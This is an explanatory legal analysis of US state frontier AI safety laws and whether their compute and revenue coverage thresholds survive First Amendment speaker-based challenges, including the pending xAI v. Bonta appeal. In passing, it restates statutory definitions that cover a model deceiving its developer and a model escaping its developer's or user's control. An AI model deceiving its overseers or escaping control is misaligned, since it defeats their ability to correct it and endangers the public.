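# Speaker-based distinctions and compute or revenue thresholds in US frontier AI laws

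## Which AI developers do the frontier laws single out, and why is that a free-speech question?

Frontier AI laws are state statutes that impose safety and transparency duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. California enacted the first in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and rewrote its law in March 2026, and Illinois enacted a third in July 2026. All three exempt most of the AI industry. A developer has duties only if the computation used to build one of its models exceeds a fixed threshold, and it has heavier duties only if its yearly revenue also exceeds a set amount.

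A statute's coverage definition determines whom it binds. Most coverage definitions raise no constitutional difficulty. Legislatures routinely exempt small businesses from labor, tax and environmental rules, and courts seldom object. But AI developers are arguably speakers, and much of what the frontier laws require of them is publishing documents. The First Amendment bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has at times treated a law with suspicion because it burdened some speakers and spared others. A covered company could therefore challenge the coverage definition itself, whether or not it objects to the individual duties. No court appears to have decided such a challenge to a frontier AI law, so any answer has to rely on analogies to rulings on other industries.

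### The two lines in California's SB 53

California's statute is the model for the other two. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53's first threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Ten thousand chips, each completing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach that number. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. A "foundation model" is one that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed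 for generality of output, and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind general chatbots fit that description.

A person who has used or intends to use that much compute becomes a "frontier developer" by training such a model or starting to train one, so the status can apply before the model is finished.

The second threshold is revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares an owner with it. The statute counts revenue from any source, so a frontier developer with few customers of its own still qualifies if its parent company sells enough advertising or software. Because the test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, a developer can enter or leave the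 class every January.

SB 53's revenue threshold matters only for companies that also cross its compute threshold. A company with $50 billion in sales that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties under the law. A startup that crosses 10^26 with hardly any sales has the lighter set of duties, and only a company above both thresholds has the full set.

Under the lighter set of duties, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a contact method, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a loss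 of control over a model that results in death or injury, and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer outside a test, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable public authority within 24 hours. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

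Large frontier developers have all of these duties and several more. The main one is to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". This document must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

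"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly here as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million each, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

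The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. The amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. They required the shorter report from developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

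An earlier draft would also have let the state's attorney general change, by regulation, which developers were covered. Under the final text, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, beginning in 2027, and recommends changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended law uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after securing lawmakers' promise to amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives both dates. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer,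 and its provisions on the framework and transparency report, follow California's nearly word for word.

New York gives all frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Before a large frontier developer can build, release or run a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts, and it must pay a proportional share of the operating costs of the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will publish a list of the companies that file, and it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

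New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but this provision does not penalize them for violations. The revenue threshold therefore determines who can face these fines as well as who must write the longer documents, which could help someone argue that the threshold matters constitutionally.

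New York's RAISE Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, or to the Empire AI consortium, a public-private research partnership. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the statutes, found no comparable exemption in California's SB 53. Unlike the compute and revenue thresholds, this exemption depends on the kind of institution developing the model. Taken literally, it would cover a university in Manhattan but not one in New Jersey that deployed an identical model in New York.

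New York's Act also seems to exclude a laboratory that a government runs itself, because it defines a "person" by a list of private entities that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". Illinois uses nearly the same list.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's version, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later. The compute and revenue thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million. SB 315 has no exemption for universities. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement (with annual renewal), published list, and penalties of $1 million and $3 million. The penalties again apply only to large frontier developers.

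Illinois added an audit requirement. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the Act's framework and transparency rules. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. California's bill and New York's first text both contained audit requirements, but lawmakers later removed them. Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states where crossing the $500 million revenue threshold subjects a developer to outside audits as well as more paperwork.

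Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states together make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

| Law | Line | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; second tier above $500 million revenue | Model report and incident reports for all; safety framework and risk summaries for large developers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
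| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two lines; exempts in-state university research | Similar to California, with a 72-hour incident deadline; large developers also file an ownership statement and pay fees | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines | Similar to New York, with whistleblower protection and a yearly outside audit of large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
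| New York RAISE Act, first text | 10^26 operations and $100 million compute cost | Safety protocol, yearly audit, ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Signed December 19, 2025; amended text replaced it |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Safety protocols before training, shutdown capability, yearly audit | Vetoed in 2024 |

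### The cost line that legislators dropped

The last two rows of the table use a third kind of threshold, the cost of training. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Its penalties would also have been based on cost, up to 10% of the compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

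New York's original text worked similarly. According to Cooley, it defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, or one derived from such a model by knowledge distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A "large developer" was a company that had spent over $5 million on compute for one frontier model and over $100 million overall. The amendment replaced the cost test and the distillation clause with a revenue test.

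When a statute requires both 10^26 operations and $100 million, the price of computing determines which threshold limits the law's coverage. The two are equivalent when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing is more expensive than that, every model over 10^26 operations already costs more than $100 million, so the cost threshold excludes nobody. If it is cheaper, a developer can pass 10^26 operations and still spend less than $100 million. At half the price, for example, the law would not apply until a model used 2 × 10^26 operations. As chips improve and computing gets cheaper, a cost threshold therefore lets developers use more computing before the law applies, whereas falling prices let more developers cross SB 53's compute threshold.

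Spending and revenue thresholds also cover different companies. While New York's bill was awaiting signature, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that a $100 million spending test might cover a distinct group of developers. A new lab that raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million on one model and had sold nothing would have been a large developer under New York's first text, but under the present text it owes only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. A court could find that the two thresholds measure different things.

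Congress could preempt (override) these state laws. Members had introduced frontier-model bills before California acted, and Cooley reported that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. A federal statute with its own threshold would raise the same speech question, because the First Amendment applies to Congress directly and to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment.

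### Which companies the laws cover today

Nobody has published an official list of the developers these laws cover. New York and Illinois will each have to keep one once their disclosure rules begin in January 2027, and until then the best figures are outside estimates. The law firm Akerman, writing shortly before Pritzker signed SB 315, put the number at "perhaps a dozen companies" and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* gives Anthropic and OpenAI as examples.

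That estimate covers companies over both the compute and revenue thresholds. Akerman describes all others as exempt from SB 315, which is not quite right, because the enacted text applies the transparency report, incident report and whistleblower rules to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It is hard to tell how many developers meet the compute threshold but not the revenue one, since none of the three states requires them to register. The group of large developers is still small enough to list by name, and that will carry some weight when a court considers whether a legislature meant to regulate a class or target particular firms.

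The laws do not cover the far larger number of companies that work with other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a business that only uses, deploys, licenses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act. A bank that runs its customer service on a rented model therefore has no duties under the Act, even though its customers read what the model writes.

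Coverage is less certain for companies that retrain models they license. The compute total includes later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but the statutes leave unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the original training run's compute toward its own total. Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law now covers them.

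Several of the companies these laws cover do not object to the thresholds. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315. Opposition came mostly from trade associations. Akerman reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet and Chamber of Progress criticized the Illinois audit requirement. The likeliest plaintiff may therefore be an association suing on its members' behalf, which would affect the kind of case it could bring.

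xAI sued to block a 2024 Colorado statute on "algorithmic discrimination". According to Akerman, xAI argued that the statute's definition of the term forced developers to adopt contested ideological positions. The United States joined the suit against Colorado, and the state repealed the statute before it took effect. Akerman thinks SB 315 is less vulnerable because it asks developers to describe their safety practices and takes no side in a political dispute. It expects the main First Amendment fight to be over compelled disclosure, a legal duty to publish or report specified information. None of the three constitutional challenges it considers most likely targets the thresholds themselves. Akerman may be right, but plaintiffs in recent litigation over social media laws have repeatedly challenged coverage definitions, sometimes successfully.

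### The terms a court would use

The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (August 2026) explains how such challenges proceed. It covers social media, but the legal tests it describes are general.

A court usually begins by asking whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message. A ban on billboards about politics would be content-based on its face. A law with neutral wording can also be content-based if the legislature adopted it to suppress a message. A content-neutral law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to what the speech says, as a limit on loudspeaker volume does.

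It is not always obvious whether a rule is content-based or content-neutral. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court considered a city rule that treated signs differently if they advertised something located elsewhere. An inspector had to read a sign to apply the rule, but the Court held the rule content-neutral because it singled out no topic and depended only on location.

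A speaker-based distinction treats speakers differently because of who they are, regardless of what they say. Such a distinction is not automatically suspect, but as the Congressional Research Service summarizes the cases, a law that targets only certain speakers can trigger closer review if the difference in treatment "threatens to suppress the expression of particular ideas or viewpoints". The fear is that a legislature that may not silence an opinion will instead burden the people who hold it. The dispute over the frontier laws is mainly about whether a threshold based on computing operations or revenue could do that.

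Plaintiffs in the social media cases go further. They argue that when a coverage definition is content-based, every duty that depends on it becomes suspect, even a duty that would be neutral on its own. A federal trial court in Virginia accepted this argument in 2026. The Virginia law limited minors' time on social media but exempted services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or online shopping, and the court held that those exemptions drew lines by subject matter. But in 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the definition in a Florida law was probably content-neutral because it described a form of expression and named no subject.

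Neither case was decided on size or revenue, but both show how much depends on the wording of a definition. They also show why challenging SB 53's definition of "frontier developer" is so ambitious. A successful challenge would leave the statute with nobody to regulate, whereas defeating a single duty would free the plaintiff only from that duty.

Once a court has classified the law, it applies one of three tests. The easiest to pass is rational-basis review, the ordinary test for economic regulation. The law passes if it is reasonably connected to some legitimate government purpose, and the challenger must show that it has no such connection. A size threshold almost always passes, because a legislature may choose to start with the biggest firms. California, New York and Illinois would most like a court to use this test.

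Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for a content-neutral law that burdens speech. The government must show that it has an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It does not have to choose the least restrictive means. States win some of these cases and lose others, depending largely on the evidence they bring.

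Courts apply strict scrutiny to most content-based laws. They presume the law unconstitutional, and the government has to prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which few laws survive. Preventing mass deaths would surely count as compelling, so the harder part of defending SB 53 would be proving that it is narrowly tailored. A challenger would argue that the law is underinclusive, meaning that it leaves out people or conduct causing the same harm. The challenger could cite the California Legislature's own finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

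"Heightened scrutiny" is a loose term for any test stricter than rational-basis review, and judges and litigants sometimes use it without specifying which test they mean. If a court finds that a threshold triggers heightened scrutiny, the state may still have a decent chance of defending its law under the intermediate test.

These tests apply only if the law burdens speech, and the states might well deny that some of the duties do. The Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) also set a more lenient standard for commercial disclosures, under which government may require businesses to provide purely factual and uncontroversial information. A state could argue that a model's release date and supported languages qualify.

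### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

The form of the lawsuit can matter as much as the test. In an as-applied challenge, a plaintiff argues that applying the law in a particular way is unconstitutional. If Anthropic, for example, successfully challenged a requirement to publish one part of its framework, the state could not enforce that requirement against it, but the rest of the law would stand. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff argues that the whole law is invalid and that the state may not enforce it against anyone.

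Facial challenges are harder to win than as-applied challenges. Outside free speech, a challenger usually has to show that a law is invalid in all its applications. In First Amendment cases, the overbreadth doctrine sets a lower bar. A law is invalid if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional "judged in relation to the statute's plainly legitimate sweep".

Even that requires a good deal of evidence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade groups brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws on how online platforms moderate content. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether the laws were valid because the record did not show the full range of what they did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court wanted to know which platforms and services the laws reached, and how much of that activity was expressive, since Facebook's curated feed might be expressive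 even if its direct messages might not be.

A trade association that brought a facial challenge to SB 53 would likewise have to show how the transparency report, the framework, the incident reports, the confidential risk summaries and the whistleblower rules each affect protected speech by large and small frontier developers. Some of those duties, such as the ban on retaliating against employees, have little to do with a developer's own expression. Arguing that the threshold invalidates the whole law is attractive partly because it could avoid this duty-by-duty analysis, though after *Moody* a court may require it anyway.

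New York and Illinois also included severability clauses, under which the rest of a law stays in force if a court strikes down part of it. These clauses can save the other provisions if a court strikes down one duty. They offer less protection if the coverage definition is unconstitutional, although a court might remove the revenue tier and keep the compute threshold.

There are two competing views on which test applies. On the first, the thresholds single out a few prominent and politically disfavored speakers and require only them to publish what the state wants to read, so courts should treat the laws as speaker-based distinctions and apply heightened scrutiny. On the second, the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million measure a developer's size and the risk its models pose, regardless of any message, so they are ordinary neutral lines like those legislatures draw for every large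 industry.

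## Do the duties in these laws regulate speech at all?

The thresholds raise a free-speech question only if the duties attached to them burden speech. Newspapers have to pay overtime, for example, and a legislature that exempted small newspapers from an overtime rule would still be regulating only overtime, so rational-basis review would apply. A court therefore has to look at what a frontier developer must do before it looks at who counts as one. California relied on this point in its reply brief in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), where it argued that the coverage definition in its children's online design law does not trigger First Amendment scrutiny.

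The exceptions for laws that regulate conduct are narrow. The leading case is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). After an undercover deputy found prostitution in an adult bookstore in western New York, the district attorney tried to close the building under a public health law that covered any premises used for prostitution. The owners objected that closing a bookstore stops it from selling books. The Supreme Court ruled against them, 6 to 3, because the state was acting against the prostitution, which was unrelated to the books. The Court said that First Amendment scrutiny applies if expressive conduct drew the penalty, or if a law about something non-expressive has the "inevitable effect of singling out those engaged in expressive activity". Its example of the second was a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use.

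New York's highest court later protected the bookstore in *Arcara* under the state constitution. A developer challenging the conduct rules in New York's RAISE Act might therefore do better in state court than *Arcara* suggests.

### Publication, reporting and conduct

The frontier laws mix duties to publish, duties to report to government and duties to behave in certain ways.

| Duty | Who owes it | Kind |
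|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers | Publication |
| Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Publication |
| Summary and redacted copy of the audit report (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Publication |
| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | Report to government |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Report to government |
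| Ownership statement (New York and Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Report to government |
| Following the published framework | Large frontier developers | Conduct |
| Yearly outside audit (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Conduct |
| No retaliation against safety staff (California and Illinois) | All frontier developers | Conduct |

The publication duties clearly regulate speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish information about its products.

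In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, a duty to report only to officials probably gets no easier treatment than a duty to publish. In 2024 the court blocked part of the children's design law, which required online services to write reports on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. The court applied strict scrutiny even though companies only had to give the reports to the attorney general on request, not publish them. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the court objected that businesses had to "opine on" harmful content. An incident report requires much less opinion. It records that something happened, when, and to which model, so it resembles the accident reports that government already requires in many industries. The confidential risk summaries are closer to the reports required by the blocked provision.

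Most of the conduct duties look safe under *Arcara*. Punishing an employee for raising a safety concern expresses nothing, and neither does refusing an auditor access to documents. The duty to follow one's own framework is harder to classify because the developer writes the rules it must obey, but the violation is still a failure to act. If a company promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and then doesn't, the state penalizes it for skipping the test. Consumer protection agencies treat broken privacy promises in much the same way.

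The analogy to *Arcara* is imperfect because New York's public health law applied to any building used for prostitution, whereas the frontier laws bind only companies that train very large general-purpose models. If training and releasing such a model is itself expression, then even the whistleblower rule falls only on companies engaged in expression, and a challenger could invoke the exception for laws that single them out. California could answer that its general labor law already protects whistleblowers at other companies, so the special rule mostly fills a gap.

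SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk fits none of these groups, because it restricts speech without compelling anything. The ban is probably constitutional when applied to statements made to sell a product, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It would be harder to defend when applied to a company's statements in a political debate about AI regulation, although SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

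### Whether a model's output is protected expression

Courts have said little about this question so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The company, whose chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), raised a First Amendment defense. A federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that statement.

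In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the judge was plainly wrong, for two reasons. The first is that people have a right to receive information, whether or not a human wrote it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that the state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home. Barthold reasons that if people may receive material from a hostile foreign government, they may surely receive it from a chatbot.

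Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that this right covers only the information that remains after government has regulated its source. In *Smith*, the Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because strict liability for every book on the shelves would have made booksellers carry fewer books, leaving the public with fewer to read.

The second reason is editorial control. A developer selects training data, sets the model's training goals and decides what the model will refuse to do. Barthold compares these decisions to those of a newspaper editor and relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, where the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feeds as expressive. On this view, it does not matter that nobody at the company chose the particular sentence a user sees.

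Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) reach nearly the opposite result in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written to defend SB 1047 before its veto. They argue that a model's weights do not convey a message from one person to another, because no human writes them and hardly anyone can read them. The outputs are not the developer's message either, because developers build general models to produce almost any content, including information nobody at the company knows and opinions nobody there holds. ChatGPT, for example, can generate a description of the western corn rootworm's mating behavior or an argument that Paul was the best Beatle.

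For these reasons, Salib and colleagues call general AI systems tools for expression. Such tools get some protection, but less than speech, and courts often apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate them. They compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But they say a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government would be invalid, and a regulator's policy of rejecting every safety certification unread might be too.

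The two sides are closer than they sound. Both would strike down a law censoring a chatbot's political output, and both accept that users have rights as listeners. They disagree about who the speaker is and how closely courts should scrutinize rules aimed at dangerous capabilities. The Beatles example is a good answer to the claim that a developer endorses each output, but a weaker one to Barthold's argument that choosing a model's training and limits is itself expressive.

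This dispute would have mattered a great deal for SB 1047 or New York's first text, which could have kept a model off the market, but it matters less for the enacted statutes. None of them forbids an output or requires a developer to get permission to release a model because of what it might generate, and a transparency report does little to limit what users can ask. The required documents are also ordinary prose that a company writes about itself, so they are the company's speech even if its models are tools.

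The dispute still affects the conduct duties, since the *Arcara* exception applies to laws that single out people engaged in expression. Calling models tools may not entirely rule out that exception, because the Court's example of a law that singles out speakers was a tax on paper and ink, which are also tools.

### Why a disclosure duty may be content-based for every developer

Disclosure duties can count as regulation of speech, which complicates the argument over thresholds. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) concerned a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached charities. The Supreme Court treated this requirement as content-based regulation because making someone say what they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech. It applied the same reasoning to required notices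 in crisis pregnancy centers in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018).

Even if SB 53 required a transparency report from everyone who releases a model, the duty would still be content-based under *Riley*, because the state would still be choosing the topics. Repealing the thresholds would therefore not save the report from strict scrutiny, and a challenger to this kind of duty may not need the speaker-based argument at all.

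A state can avoid strict scrutiny mainly by showing that the disclosure is commercial speech. The Supreme Court usually describes commercial speech as speech that proposes a commercial transaction, with advertising as the standard example. There are two competing tests for commercial disclosures.

*Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) involved New York's ban on advertising that promoted electricity use. Under the case's test, a restriction on truthful commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The test is a form of intermediate scrutiny.

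In *Zauderer*, an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let the state require him to disclose that possibility. Under *Zauderer*, the required statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial. The state also needs a substantial interest to which the requirement is reasonably connected, and the requirement fails if it is unjustified or places too heavy a burden on the speaker. Most disclosures that qualify for this test survive it.

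Courts disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies. Some apply it to almost any factual product disclosure, while some judges would confine it to correcting deceptive advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrow reading a minority position but think the law has become less predictable since *NIFLA*. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. It later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, which made the warnings controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that social media companies report how they moderate subjects such as hate speech.

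Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are separating disclosures that tell users how a product works from those that make a company describe its own product as harmful. Courts have not adopted this as a rule, but it explains several of the results. It may also explain why the Ninth Circuit recently treated parts of California's climate disclosure laws differently. The parties in that case had argued over compelled speech and factual commercial disclosure, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, which both call for more estimation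 and judgment.

SB 53's publication duties would probably divide along similar lines. The basic product facts in a transparency report are easy to defend. The safety framework is harder to defend because it concerns mass casualties, and most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer, so it is hard to describe as information about a transaction. A challenger could add that experts disagree about whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all, much as they disagree about glyphosate. California's best reply is that the law requires a developer to describe its own approach, not to call its model dangerous. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible can explain how it reached that view.

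If a disclosure does qualify for *Zauderer*, the challenger needs a separate reason for closer review. A claim that the thresholds single out certain speakers could provide one. The same is true of the conduct duties, which otherwise get rational-basis review. The speaker-based argument could therefore help a challenger most against the duties that are least like compelled opinion.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

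A pending case over California's AB 2013 may settle much of this question for the state. AB 2013, a separate statute from September 2024, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since the start of 2022.

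AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold and exempts nobody because of company size (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A two-person startup that fine-tunes a model for public use must provide the same summary as OpenAI. The exemptions depend on a system's purpose and cover systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national-security systems available only to federal entities.

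xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued on December 29, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. The First Amendment challenge is as-applied.

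On free speech, xAI made the *Riley* argument that any duty to state particular facts is content-based. It also accused California of viewpoint discrimination. It argued that the exemptions show the state considers some ideas, such as training data for military or aviation models, important enough to keep secret, while it makes developers reveal the data behind creative-writing models. xAI called these distinctions "proxies for viewpoint discrimination" and cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. It also argued that California wanted to influence what Grok says, pointing to a legislative analysis's references to finding and reducing bias in AI systems.

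The argument from the exemptions is weak, as Sokhansanj (2026) says in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, because exempting security and defense systems does not obviously favor any viewpoint. An autopilot's training data, for example, contain no opinion opposed to one in a poetry model's data. Still, a challenger might use this kind of argument to attack a coverage definition as a pretext for viewpoint discrimination. That would be harder to do with SB 53's thresholds, whose only requirement about a model's purpose is that it be general. xAI did not argue in its motion that AB 2013 was speaker-based, and it had little basis for doing so because the law has no size threshold.

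Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Los Angeles area denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints much of his reasoning. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose among the AI models on the market. Someone buying a model for medical work, for example, might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. He also rejected the claim about bias, because the phrase xAI quoted about biased data came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute suggested a plan to control what models say.

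However, Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, the more lenient test California wanted, because the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, though he wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial. He thought it implausible that no consumer could use a summary of training data, but he also thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law demanded too much. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, as The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he also faulted the company for relying on generalizations and hypotheticals about the industry.

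xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which the trial court itself had called insufficient, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. California replied that facts which help people choose a product are "classic commercial speech", in the words quoted by MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

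Several groups filed briefs on California's side. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compared the summaries to an ingredient label. It answered the objection that a legally required summary is not commercial speech because it does not propose a sale by citing *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). There, the Ninth Circuit noted that courts had developed that definition of commercial speech for voluntary speech such as advertising, so it suits compelled reports poorly. The Knight Institute usually argues for stronger free-speech protection, but its brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), asked for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about products.

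The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. It found no published decision as of November 28. Bernal has paused the trial court proceedings, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the judges could affirm on the thin record and say little about the law.

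In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, advocates who support AB 2013 say that xAI will probably lose, but that a sweeping win for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The ruling would bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. In 2001, the circuit that covers New York applied *Zauderer* to a rule requiring labels on products containing mercury, although the rule was unrelated to deceptive advertising.

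If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, SB 53's publication duties would be very hard to defend, whatever thresholds the law used. If it applied *Central Hudson*, California would already face intermediate scrutiny, and the thresholds would matter mainly as evidence of how well the law fits its purpose. Challengers would most need to show that California had singled out particular speakers if the court applied *Zauderer*.

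## When do Sorrell and Citizens United make a rule aimed at certain speakers suspect?

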